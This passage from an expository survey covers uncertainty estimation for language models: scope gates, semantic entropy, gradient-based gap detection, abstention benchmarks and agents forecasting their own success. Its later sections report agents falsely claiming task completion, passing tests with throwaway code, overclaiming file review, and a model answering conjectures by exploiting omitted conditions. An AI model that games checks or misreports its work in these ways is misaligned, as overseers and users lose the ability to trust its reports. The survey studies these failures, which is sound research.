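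$$S_\ell(x) = \sigma(w_\ell^\top z_\ell(x) + b_\ell).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the request looks more out-of-scope. The researchers test each layer on further examples and keep the one with the highest AUROC.

They then set the threshold by conformal prediction, as for the sets of image classes. They score $M$ in-scope requests that played no part in the fitting and choose a threshold that about 95% of them pass. For a tolerated rate $\varepsilon$, here 5%, the guarantee is

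$$P(\text{gate rejects an in-scope request}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

With 199 calibration requests, the limit is 5.5%. The guarantee assumes that future in-scope requests are exchangeable with the calibration ones, and it doesn't cover how many out-of-scope requests the gate catches.

A final step tests whether a whole stream of requests differs from normal traffic. The evidence $E$ starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by

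$$\frac{0.30}{0.055} = 5.45 \;\text{ if rejected,} \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.945} = 0.74 \;\text{ if accepted.}$$

The researchers chose the 0.30 rejection rate beforehand to represent unusual traffic. If the gate rejects 5.5% of requests, the average multiplier is $0.055 \times 5.45 + 0.945 \times 0.74 = 1$, so the evidence does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often the operator checks. Three rejections in a row would take it to 162.

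The researchers tested the gate in six settings. The table shows the share of test requests the gate rejected with the linear score and with the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the in-scope requests and is fitted without out-of-scope examples.

| In scope | Test requests | Linear | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning task | 40% | 0% |
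| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds | 4% | 18% |
| The same 38 kinds | Reworded requests of those kinds | 13% | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 6% | 5% |

The gate works well when the subject changes completely, but not when both the in-scope and out-of-scope requests are about banking. In that setting the linear score had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate comparison using Llama 2, it reached 0.96 on the same collection of banking requests. The out-of-scope examples used for fitting may explain the difference, because a linear classifier learns only how those examples differ from in-scope requests. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate depends on how representative the examples are.

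The newsgroup result shows why a good AUROC isn't enough. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.84 but rejected nothing. The threshold is near the 95th percentile, so this can happen if each new text scores higher than only about 84% of newsgroup posts.

The detector based on the Mahalanobis score misclassified requests with unusual wording as unsupported. It rejected every request that another language model had reworded, even though the rewording did not change what the customer wanted. A bank that used this detector might turn away customers who phrase an ordinary request in an unfamiliar way.

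The evidence that a stream has changed can also be strong when the gate misses most out-of-scope requests. With the multipliers above, the evidence tends to grow whenever the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests. With the Mahalanobis score, the gate rejected only 18% of the other kinds of banking request, yet the evidence reached 100 in 76% of the test streams, so an operator would learn that the traffic had changed.

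### Scope detection from in-scope text alone

A bank can't collect examples of everything its customers might ask. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) detect out-of-scope text using only in-scope examples. They pass each layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into thousands of features. People can interpret many of these features, such as "terms related to acquisitions". They keep the ten strongest features at each layer and count how often each feature in one layer is followed by each feature in the next. A text gets a high anomaly score if its transitions are rare in the in-scope examples.

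They compared this with a likelihood ratio, which scores a text by how much more probable it becomes after developers fine-tune the model on in-scope text. The original model serves as the background density. The table shows, for Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, how many in-scope texts each method wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

| In scope | Out of scope | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
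|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| Five kinds of request | Two other kinds | 15% | 15% |
| 150 kinds of request | Requests of no listed kind | 83% | 56% |

Neither method is best in every case. Shaheen and Mendelson think the feature method fails in the last row because its features are too coarse to separate 150 narrow kinds of request. A model with nine billion parameters lowered the error to 48%.

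Some of the decisions counted as errors on news topics are arguably correct. When business news was in scope, the method accepted an article about the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, but the data set classifies that article as science and technology. More data wouldn't settle such a case, because someone has to decide which service should handle an article that fits both topics.

### Comparing sampled answers by meaning

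A request can be within an assistant's remit and still be about something the model never learnt. Semantic entropy looks for such gaps by asking the same question several times. Because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, its answers can vary. *HalluScan* (2026) explains that the method groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is

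$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Ten different wordings of "Paris" would have an entropy of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ if each counted separately, but they form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. A second language model usually does the grouping, for example by checking whether two answers imply each other. The table gives invented results for four questions.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Right answers |
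|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris", in ten wordings | 0 | 10 |
| Year a bridge opened | 1931 six times, 1932 three times, 1936 once | 0.90 | 6 |
| Any river in France | Ten different French rivers | 2.30 | 10 |
| Capital of Australia | "Sydney" ten times | 0 | 0 |

For the bridge, the entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$. This is a useful warning, although the most common answer is right. A strict threshold would make the assistant withhold that answer, and such false alarms are likely to be most common for rare facts that a model has only partly learnt. A question with many right answers, such as the one about rivers, can also look like one the model can't answer.

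The method misses errors like the Australian example, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. The study found that other errors become much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stay equally common or become more common. All four types of detector it tested performed poorly on them.

Sampling may therefore miss a larger share of a better model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions, and a larger model makes 50 of each. A detector that catches only the inconsistent errors misses 20% of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's.

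Sampling more answers doesn't help detect an error if the model gives the answer "Sydney" every time. The study adds evidence from the hidden states of a second language model, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. This improved detection in three model families, but it can't be expected to catch a mistake that both models learnt from the same source.

### Hallucination as an out-of-distribution problem

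Factual errors of this kind are often called hallucinations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for incorrect "facts" that a model states with high confidence. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues use it for any incorrect answer, including arithmetic errors, and try to detect such answers with out-of-distribution detection methods.

They treat each step of writing as a classification task in which every token is a class. One of their scores measures how far the network's features $z$ are from the point where another token would overtake the chosen one. If the chosen token has weights $w_{\hat c}$ and an alternative has weights $w_c$, the distance is

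$$D = \frac{\text{difference between the two logits}}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert}.$$

A logit difference of 3 divided by a weight difference of length 2 gives a distance of 1.5. The method divides this distance by $z$'s distance from the average training feature, then averages the ratio over the most likely alternative tokens and over all tokens in the answer. A low average suggests that the answer is wrong.

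Since the average training feature is unavailable, the researchers replace it with the point at which the network assigns every token the same probability. For the Llama model in their case study, this point is zero. In a test of a related score on commonsense questions, this substitute gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for an average computed from the training questions in the same data set.

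On three sets of reasoning questions, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78 with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while semantic entropy reached 0.59 to 0.70. But the main comparison used only three samples per question for semantic entropy. If the method just counts answers, three samples can give only three scores: 0 when all agree, 0.64 when two agree and 1.10 when none do. The distance score's advantage can also shrink on trivia questions with answers of only a few tokens.

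The score comes from out-of-distribution detection, but it measures doubt about the answer without comparing the question with the training data. A model that has firmly learnt a falsehood may therefore score well while repeating it.

### Knowledge gaps from gradients

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, use the gradient to look for gaps in a model's knowledge. The gradient shows how a network's weights would have to change to reduce a loss. The method has two versions, neither of which needs to be given the correct answer. One uses the model's uncertainty about its first token as the loss, so it can run before the model answers. The other computes the loss after the model answers, treating that answer as correct.

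At each layer, the researchers estimate how many independent directions the gradient involves. If their strengths, from largest to smallest, are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the first version uses

$$\text{stable rank} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}.$$

Strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 2, and four equal strengths give a stable rank of 4. The researchers divide the gradient's stable rank by that of the layer's hidden states, partly because longer inputs increase both. In one test, the correlation with input length was 0.36 for the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 for the ratio.

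The ratios for questions the model gets right overlap heavily with those for questions it gets wrong, but the two groups change differently from layer to layer. A small classifier learns these patterns from questions labelled by whether the model usually answers them correctly. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the version that needs no answer had an AUROC of 0.89 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 0.90 on trivia. The version that uses the answer reached 0.96 on competition mathematics problems.

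Those labels record only whether the answers were right, so a high score doesn't show that the model lacks a fact. The model may have learned every formula a mathematics problem requires and still make a calculation error. The gradient doesn't indicate the right answer either, because its target is the model's own output.

The methods differ in what they need before use:

| Method | Examples for fitting | Labelled errors for fitting |
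|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | In-scope and out-of-scope requests | No |
| Feature transitions | In-scope texts | No |
| Semantic entropy | None | No |
| Distance between tokens | None, or questions with known answers to choose how many alternatives to use | Optional |
| GRADE | Questions with answers marked right or wrong | Yes |

Testing the last three methods and choosing a threshold that catches, for example, 90% of errors always require answers marked right or wrong. The scope detectors require only labels showing which requests are in scope.

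A classifier fitted on labelled errors might learn what makes one set of questions hard and fail on another. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this by fitting GRADE on one data set and using it on others. The version that uses the model's answer transferred best. The version that runs before the model answers lost much of its accuracy on some new data sets, but did better on Natural Questions and trivia.

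GRADE was also more robust to rewording than an earlier method based on hidden states. The test kept only rewordings that didn't change whether the model answered correctly, so any change in the detector's verdict came from the wording. Semantic entropy and the distance score avoid fitting to one topic, but a threshold chosen on trivia may still be wrong for medical questions.

### Questions that have no answer

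The question "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why a model should sometimes ask for more information or decline to answer. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some lack a key detail or rest on a false premise, while others have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Others are about events after a model's training, and have answers that the model couldn't have learnt.

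The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting the information before the final question. A problem such as "A baker makes 96 rolls and sells 70. How many are left?" becomes "How many are left?". They then measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out a false premise all counted as abstaining.

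Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. The models rarely declined questions they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too often.

Two models fine-tuned to reason in writing abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

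The researchers also followed one model through post-training and found that abstention fell during the stage that rewards answers a program can verify. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring rewards guessing.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. If it makes the same kinds of mistake for every model, the measured drop would be smaller than the real one. But the researchers checked it on responses from GPT-4o and a standard Llama model, so it may be less accurate on reasoning models' long answers. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

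A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) increased abstention. An operator who tries this should also measure how often the model declines questions it could answer, because an instruction to be cautious could increase those refusals too.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal states of reasoning models indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models fail to abstain when it can't. If so, a classifier on the hidden states, like SCOPE's, might detect unanswerable problems that the model goes on to answer. The classifier would need labelled examples of unanswerable problems. SCOPE's results on banking requests are a reason to test it separately on each kind, since a classifier trained to detect missing numbers in arithmetic may miss a false premise in a history question.

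## AI agents that forecast their own success

A chat model's confidence usually refers to a single answer. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or searching the web and then reading the results. Someone who gives an agent an hour's work wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, which is harder to forecast and to check than whether a single answer is correct.

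### One outcome for many steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent that states 95% at every step is perfectly calibrated about its steps, but it would mislead anyone who took 95% as the chance of completing the task correctly.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore scores whole runs. It reduces the confidence the agent states at each step to one number by taking the last value, the average or the minimum. In this example, all three are 95%. Multiplying the values gives the right answer here, but would be too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. A simpler method is to ask the agent, at each step, how likely the task is to succeed.

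Each run supplies only one label, success or failure, for all the forecasts made during it. With one forecast per step, a hundred runs of 50 steps produce 5,000 forecasts but only 100 outcomes. For a success rate near 30%, 100 outcomes give a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, while 5,000 independent outcomes would give about 1.3. The label also arrives only after the agent has spent the time and money on the run.

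Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Most studies use programming tasks and count an attempt as successful if the agent's changes pass tests it can't see.

### Forecasts before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test so that models couldn't solve a task before making their forecast.

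In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing and got nothing for declining, so by Chow's rule it should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. It learned the outcomes of only the jobs it accepted.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose although it hadn't become better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the chances of success they stated, so bad forecasts were the main reason for their poor results.

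The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in software projects. The models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models gathered information about a task, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

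Overconfidence also appears in newer models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two models with nine billion parameters on command-line tasks. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's average forecast was 13 percentage points above its success rate, and the small models' forecasts were 22 and 38 points above theirs. All three gaps were slightly wider on a harder set. GLM-5.2 succeeded in about 73% of attempts on the first set and had a Brier score of 0.21. It would have scored 0.20 or better if it had forecast 73% every time.

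Suvarna and colleagues also show that forecasting success is a different skill from recognising it. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of success, succeeded once in 32 attempts, and then judged 31 of those attempts successful. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%, but Qwen3.5-9B failed every time, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts.

Models of such different ability may make identical forecasts because they mostly judge how hard a task looks in general. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) found evidence of this by asking 20 models whether they could answer specific questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Knowing that one model said yes and another said no barely helped predict which would do better,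 beyond the difference in their overall accuracy. However, the study used single questions rather than agent tasks.

### Judging finished work

An attempt provides more evidence about whether an agent will succeed, but this doesn't always improve forecasts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made at different times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code. One copy of a model did the task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, while others reviewed the finished changes. A third group reviewed the changes with instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

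| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

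All the average forecasts were far too high. The best Brier score for any model was 0.26, while each model would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23 if it had forecast its own overall success rate for every task.

For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than ordinary reviews of the solutions did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the forecast before the attempt gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

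The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% intervals for GPT's AUROC overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All three models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies. In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than at the first step. Those models could review their whole run, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only the code and the changes.

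Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, which improves calibration whenever forecasts are too high. For GPT, the drop was about the same on good and bad solutions, so an engineer with some labelled outcomes could get the same benefit by rescaling the original forecasts. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on bad solutions, as they should, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

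Forecasts made partway through a run are a poor guide to when to stop an agent. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% one quarter of the way through a run to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. A supervisor who stopped every run with a falling forecast would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in agents that search the web to answer hard questions. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60, but at the last step, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. These agents often give up on one line of search and try another, so their uncertainty halfway through may concern a line they are about to abandon. Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening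 midway.

An AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the code reviewers achieved, possibly because a search agent can compare a name with every clue in the question, while a code reviewer has to guess what the hidden tests will check.

### A hundred open conjectures

Open problems in mathematics have no answer key, whereas programming tasks have tests and search questions have known answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one. It recorded its forecasts on 12 August 2026 and worked on the problems until 1 September.

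The researchers then removed 13 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it compiled the list. Three others were not clear true-or-false questions. The model had answered the last two only by exploiting the omission of conditions from the written versions.

Of the remaining 87 problems, the model solved 9, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions.

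| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90 and above | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The forecasts were too high in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 equals the gap between the average forecast and the success rate. The Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.09.

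The forecasts still seemed useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. If the pattern is real, a mathematician choosing where to start would have done better with the forecasts.

Nine successes are too few to be confident of that, and five of them came from two groups of closely related problems. In an appendix, Khaitan and colleagues recalculate the AUROC for the 92 problems open at the time of the forecasts, keeping related problems together. The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.91, so the model may have ranked the problems no better than chance.

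The paper also doesn't report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longest on the problems it rated most promising, its forecasts could have helped cause the successes they predicted. A sepsis alarm can also change the outcome it forecasts, but this usually makes the forecast look less accurate.

The way the model chose the problems also limits the result. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and the model has a 10% chance of solving each. It forecasts 60% for 100 of them and 5% for the rest. Its average forecast over all 1,000 is 10.5%, close to the true 10%, but a study of the 100 problems it rated highly would find forecasts 50 points too high. Choosing problems by forecast selects those on which the model was too optimistic. This overconfidence matters to anyone who uses the model's shortlist, but it doesn't show how accurate its forecasts would be on conjectures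 chosen by someone else.

The study includes only problems with forecasts of 0.50 or higher. Some problems with lower forecasts may be obviously hopeless, and including them could raise the AUROC, because the model would correctly rank many of them below the problems it solved.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions with Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap. The researchers also confirmed that no file contained a placeholder for a missing step or relied on unusual axioms. The resulting correctness labels are far more reliable than another model's opinion, but each applies only to the exact statement in the file.

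Some of those statements are conditional because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks several theories that geometric analysis depends on. Where a proof needed a result from one of them, the researchers entered it as a hypothesis. Lean then verifies that the conclusion follows from the hypothesis, but mathematicians have to judge whether the hypothesis is true.

The paper's appendix lists assumed results for eight of the nine solutions, although according to its abstract this affects "a couple of questions". The ninth solution uses standard formulas as definitions. The paper describes four other certificates as essentially unconditional, none of which counts towards the nine. Two are for problems solved before the forecasts, and the other two are for the answers that exploited missing conditions.

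One of these answers shows how a valid proof can miss the point. The conjecture concerned functions $f$ that satisfy an equation built from

$$w = (\det D^2 f)^a,$$

where $\det D^2 f$ measures how the function curves and $a$ is a fixed number. It claimed that, for most values of $a$, every suitable solution is quadratic. The written version forgot to exclude $a = 0$. Anything positive to the power 0 is 1, so $w$ is constant, its derivatives vanish and the equation holds for every suitable function. The model pointed to $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2) + x^4$, which isn't quadratic. Lean accepted the proof, because the statement as written really is false.

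The researchers checked that the Lean statements matched the mathematics by having one model translate each statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This caught two errors in earlier drafts. All 13 final files passed, including the two that exploited missing conditions, because the comparison can detect a bad translation into Lean but not a careless statement of the original problem.

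Lean can't confirm failures either. The researchers counted a conjecture as a failure if the model hadn't solved it by the deadline, and a longer deadline might have turned some failures into successes. The model's instructions mentioned "one or two focused sessions", but the campaign lasted nearly three weeks. Such forecasts are easier to check if they specify a fixed amount of time or computing power.

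### Training on the final outcome

An agent can learn to forecast its own success if many outcomes are available to learn from. Damani and colleagues rewarded a chat model according to the Brier score of its confidence in a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the idea to every step of a long task. Its main experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that reports whether the agent completed the task.

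The agent attempts each task six times and states its confidence $c$ in eventual success at every step. If the attempt succeeds, all of its steps get the label $Y = 1$; otherwise they all get $Y = 0$. In one version, the reward for a step is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 + 0.1 \times 4c(1-c) + 0.2\,e.$$

The first part is 1 minus the Brier score. The term with $4c(1-c)$ is largest at $c = 0.5$ and discourages the agent from always stating 0 or 1. The last term rewards the agent for stating its confidence in the required form, in which case $e$ is 1. Training also rewards success at the task and compares each attempt with the average of the six.

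The second term slightly spoils the scoring rule. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward is highest at

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4},$$

so an agent with a 5.7% chance of success should state 18%. That is close to what happened. The average step had a 5.7% success rate, and this version's average confidence after training was 16%.

Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But an agent that succeeded 5.7% of the time and always forecast 5.7% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

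AUROC must also be interpreted with attempt length in mind. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long on average. A late step is therefore probably part of a failure. A rule that ignores the agent and lowers its score with every step had an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's runs, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. Even after training, the agent's confidence did not have a higher AUROC than this rule.

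Hathidara removes most of this effect by looking only at the first three steps, where the rule does no better than guessing. Training raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over those steps, and from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 at the first step alone. The AUROC hardly changed in a control version that rewarded formatting but not calibration.

The remaining gain could come from recognising hard tasks or from recognising attempts that are going badly. For example, an agent might succeed in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. If it states a confidence of 0.83 throughout every easy attempt and 0.17 throughout every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. Within each task, though, its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives failures the same confidence as successes.

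The trained agent resembled this example. To separate the two abilities, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterward, and no version met Hathidara's preset criterion for improvement. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

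The training method partly explains this. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step gets the label 0, and the agent learns to state low confidence throughout that task. It can learn to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task only when the results are mixed.

Such an agent can help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but the operator can't yet rely on it to call for help when an attempt at a manageable task goes wrong. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training seemed to improve how well the agent compared attempts at the same task in the first few steps. But its AUROC over those steps was only about 0.5, which is chance level, and Hathidara couldn't rule out that the gain came from better formatting.

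### Tasks that return no outcome

Hathidara's method depends on a simulator that reports whether each of thousands of attempts succeeded. Tasks such as market analysis have no such automatic check. Kaddour and colleagues identify its absence as the main obstacle to training agents to assess their own work, since the alternatives are expensive human judgements or substitute metrics that may not measure success.

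An agent's claim that it finished a task is a poor substitute for checking the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that operate simulated phone and computer apps, where a database records what happened. Agents that explicitly report completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), one agent asked to return a purchase, received a forged confirmation, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

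Tests that the agent chooses to run are better evidence, but not enough. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that when an agent tested the right part of a program and the tests passed, 28% of the solutions failed the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add to the same software in stages, only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%.

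Hidden test results can also be the wrong label for training an agent to forecast its own success. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that could use the test results while they worked. They passed the tests with a throwaway demonstration, while the software library the user had requested was unused or missing. An agent trained on those results would learn to forecast whether it will pass the tests rather than whether it will deliver the library.

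The same problem arises if a second model, the judge, supplies the labels. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks, and the judge approves every success and half of the failures. The judge then approves 70% of the tasks. A Brier reward based on its verdicts trains the agent to state 70%, so the agent appears perfectly calibrated against those verdicts although it is overconfident by 30 points. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* suggests that judges are likely to make such errors, because they infer completion from the confident wording that accompanies false claims of success.

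A judge who reads only the final report could also discourage honesty. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they didn't look at every file. An agent that admits this may get a lower mark than one that claims to have read everything. The paper doesn't test whether such grading has taught agents to overclaim, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check.

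A company can still have experts examine a random sample of finished work. If the success rate is near 60%, a sample of 92 tasks would be enough, the same number of cases a hospital needs to check a sepsis alarm's detection rate. At four hours per task, the review would take one person more than nine weeks of full-time work, and the company may have switched to a new model before it is finished.
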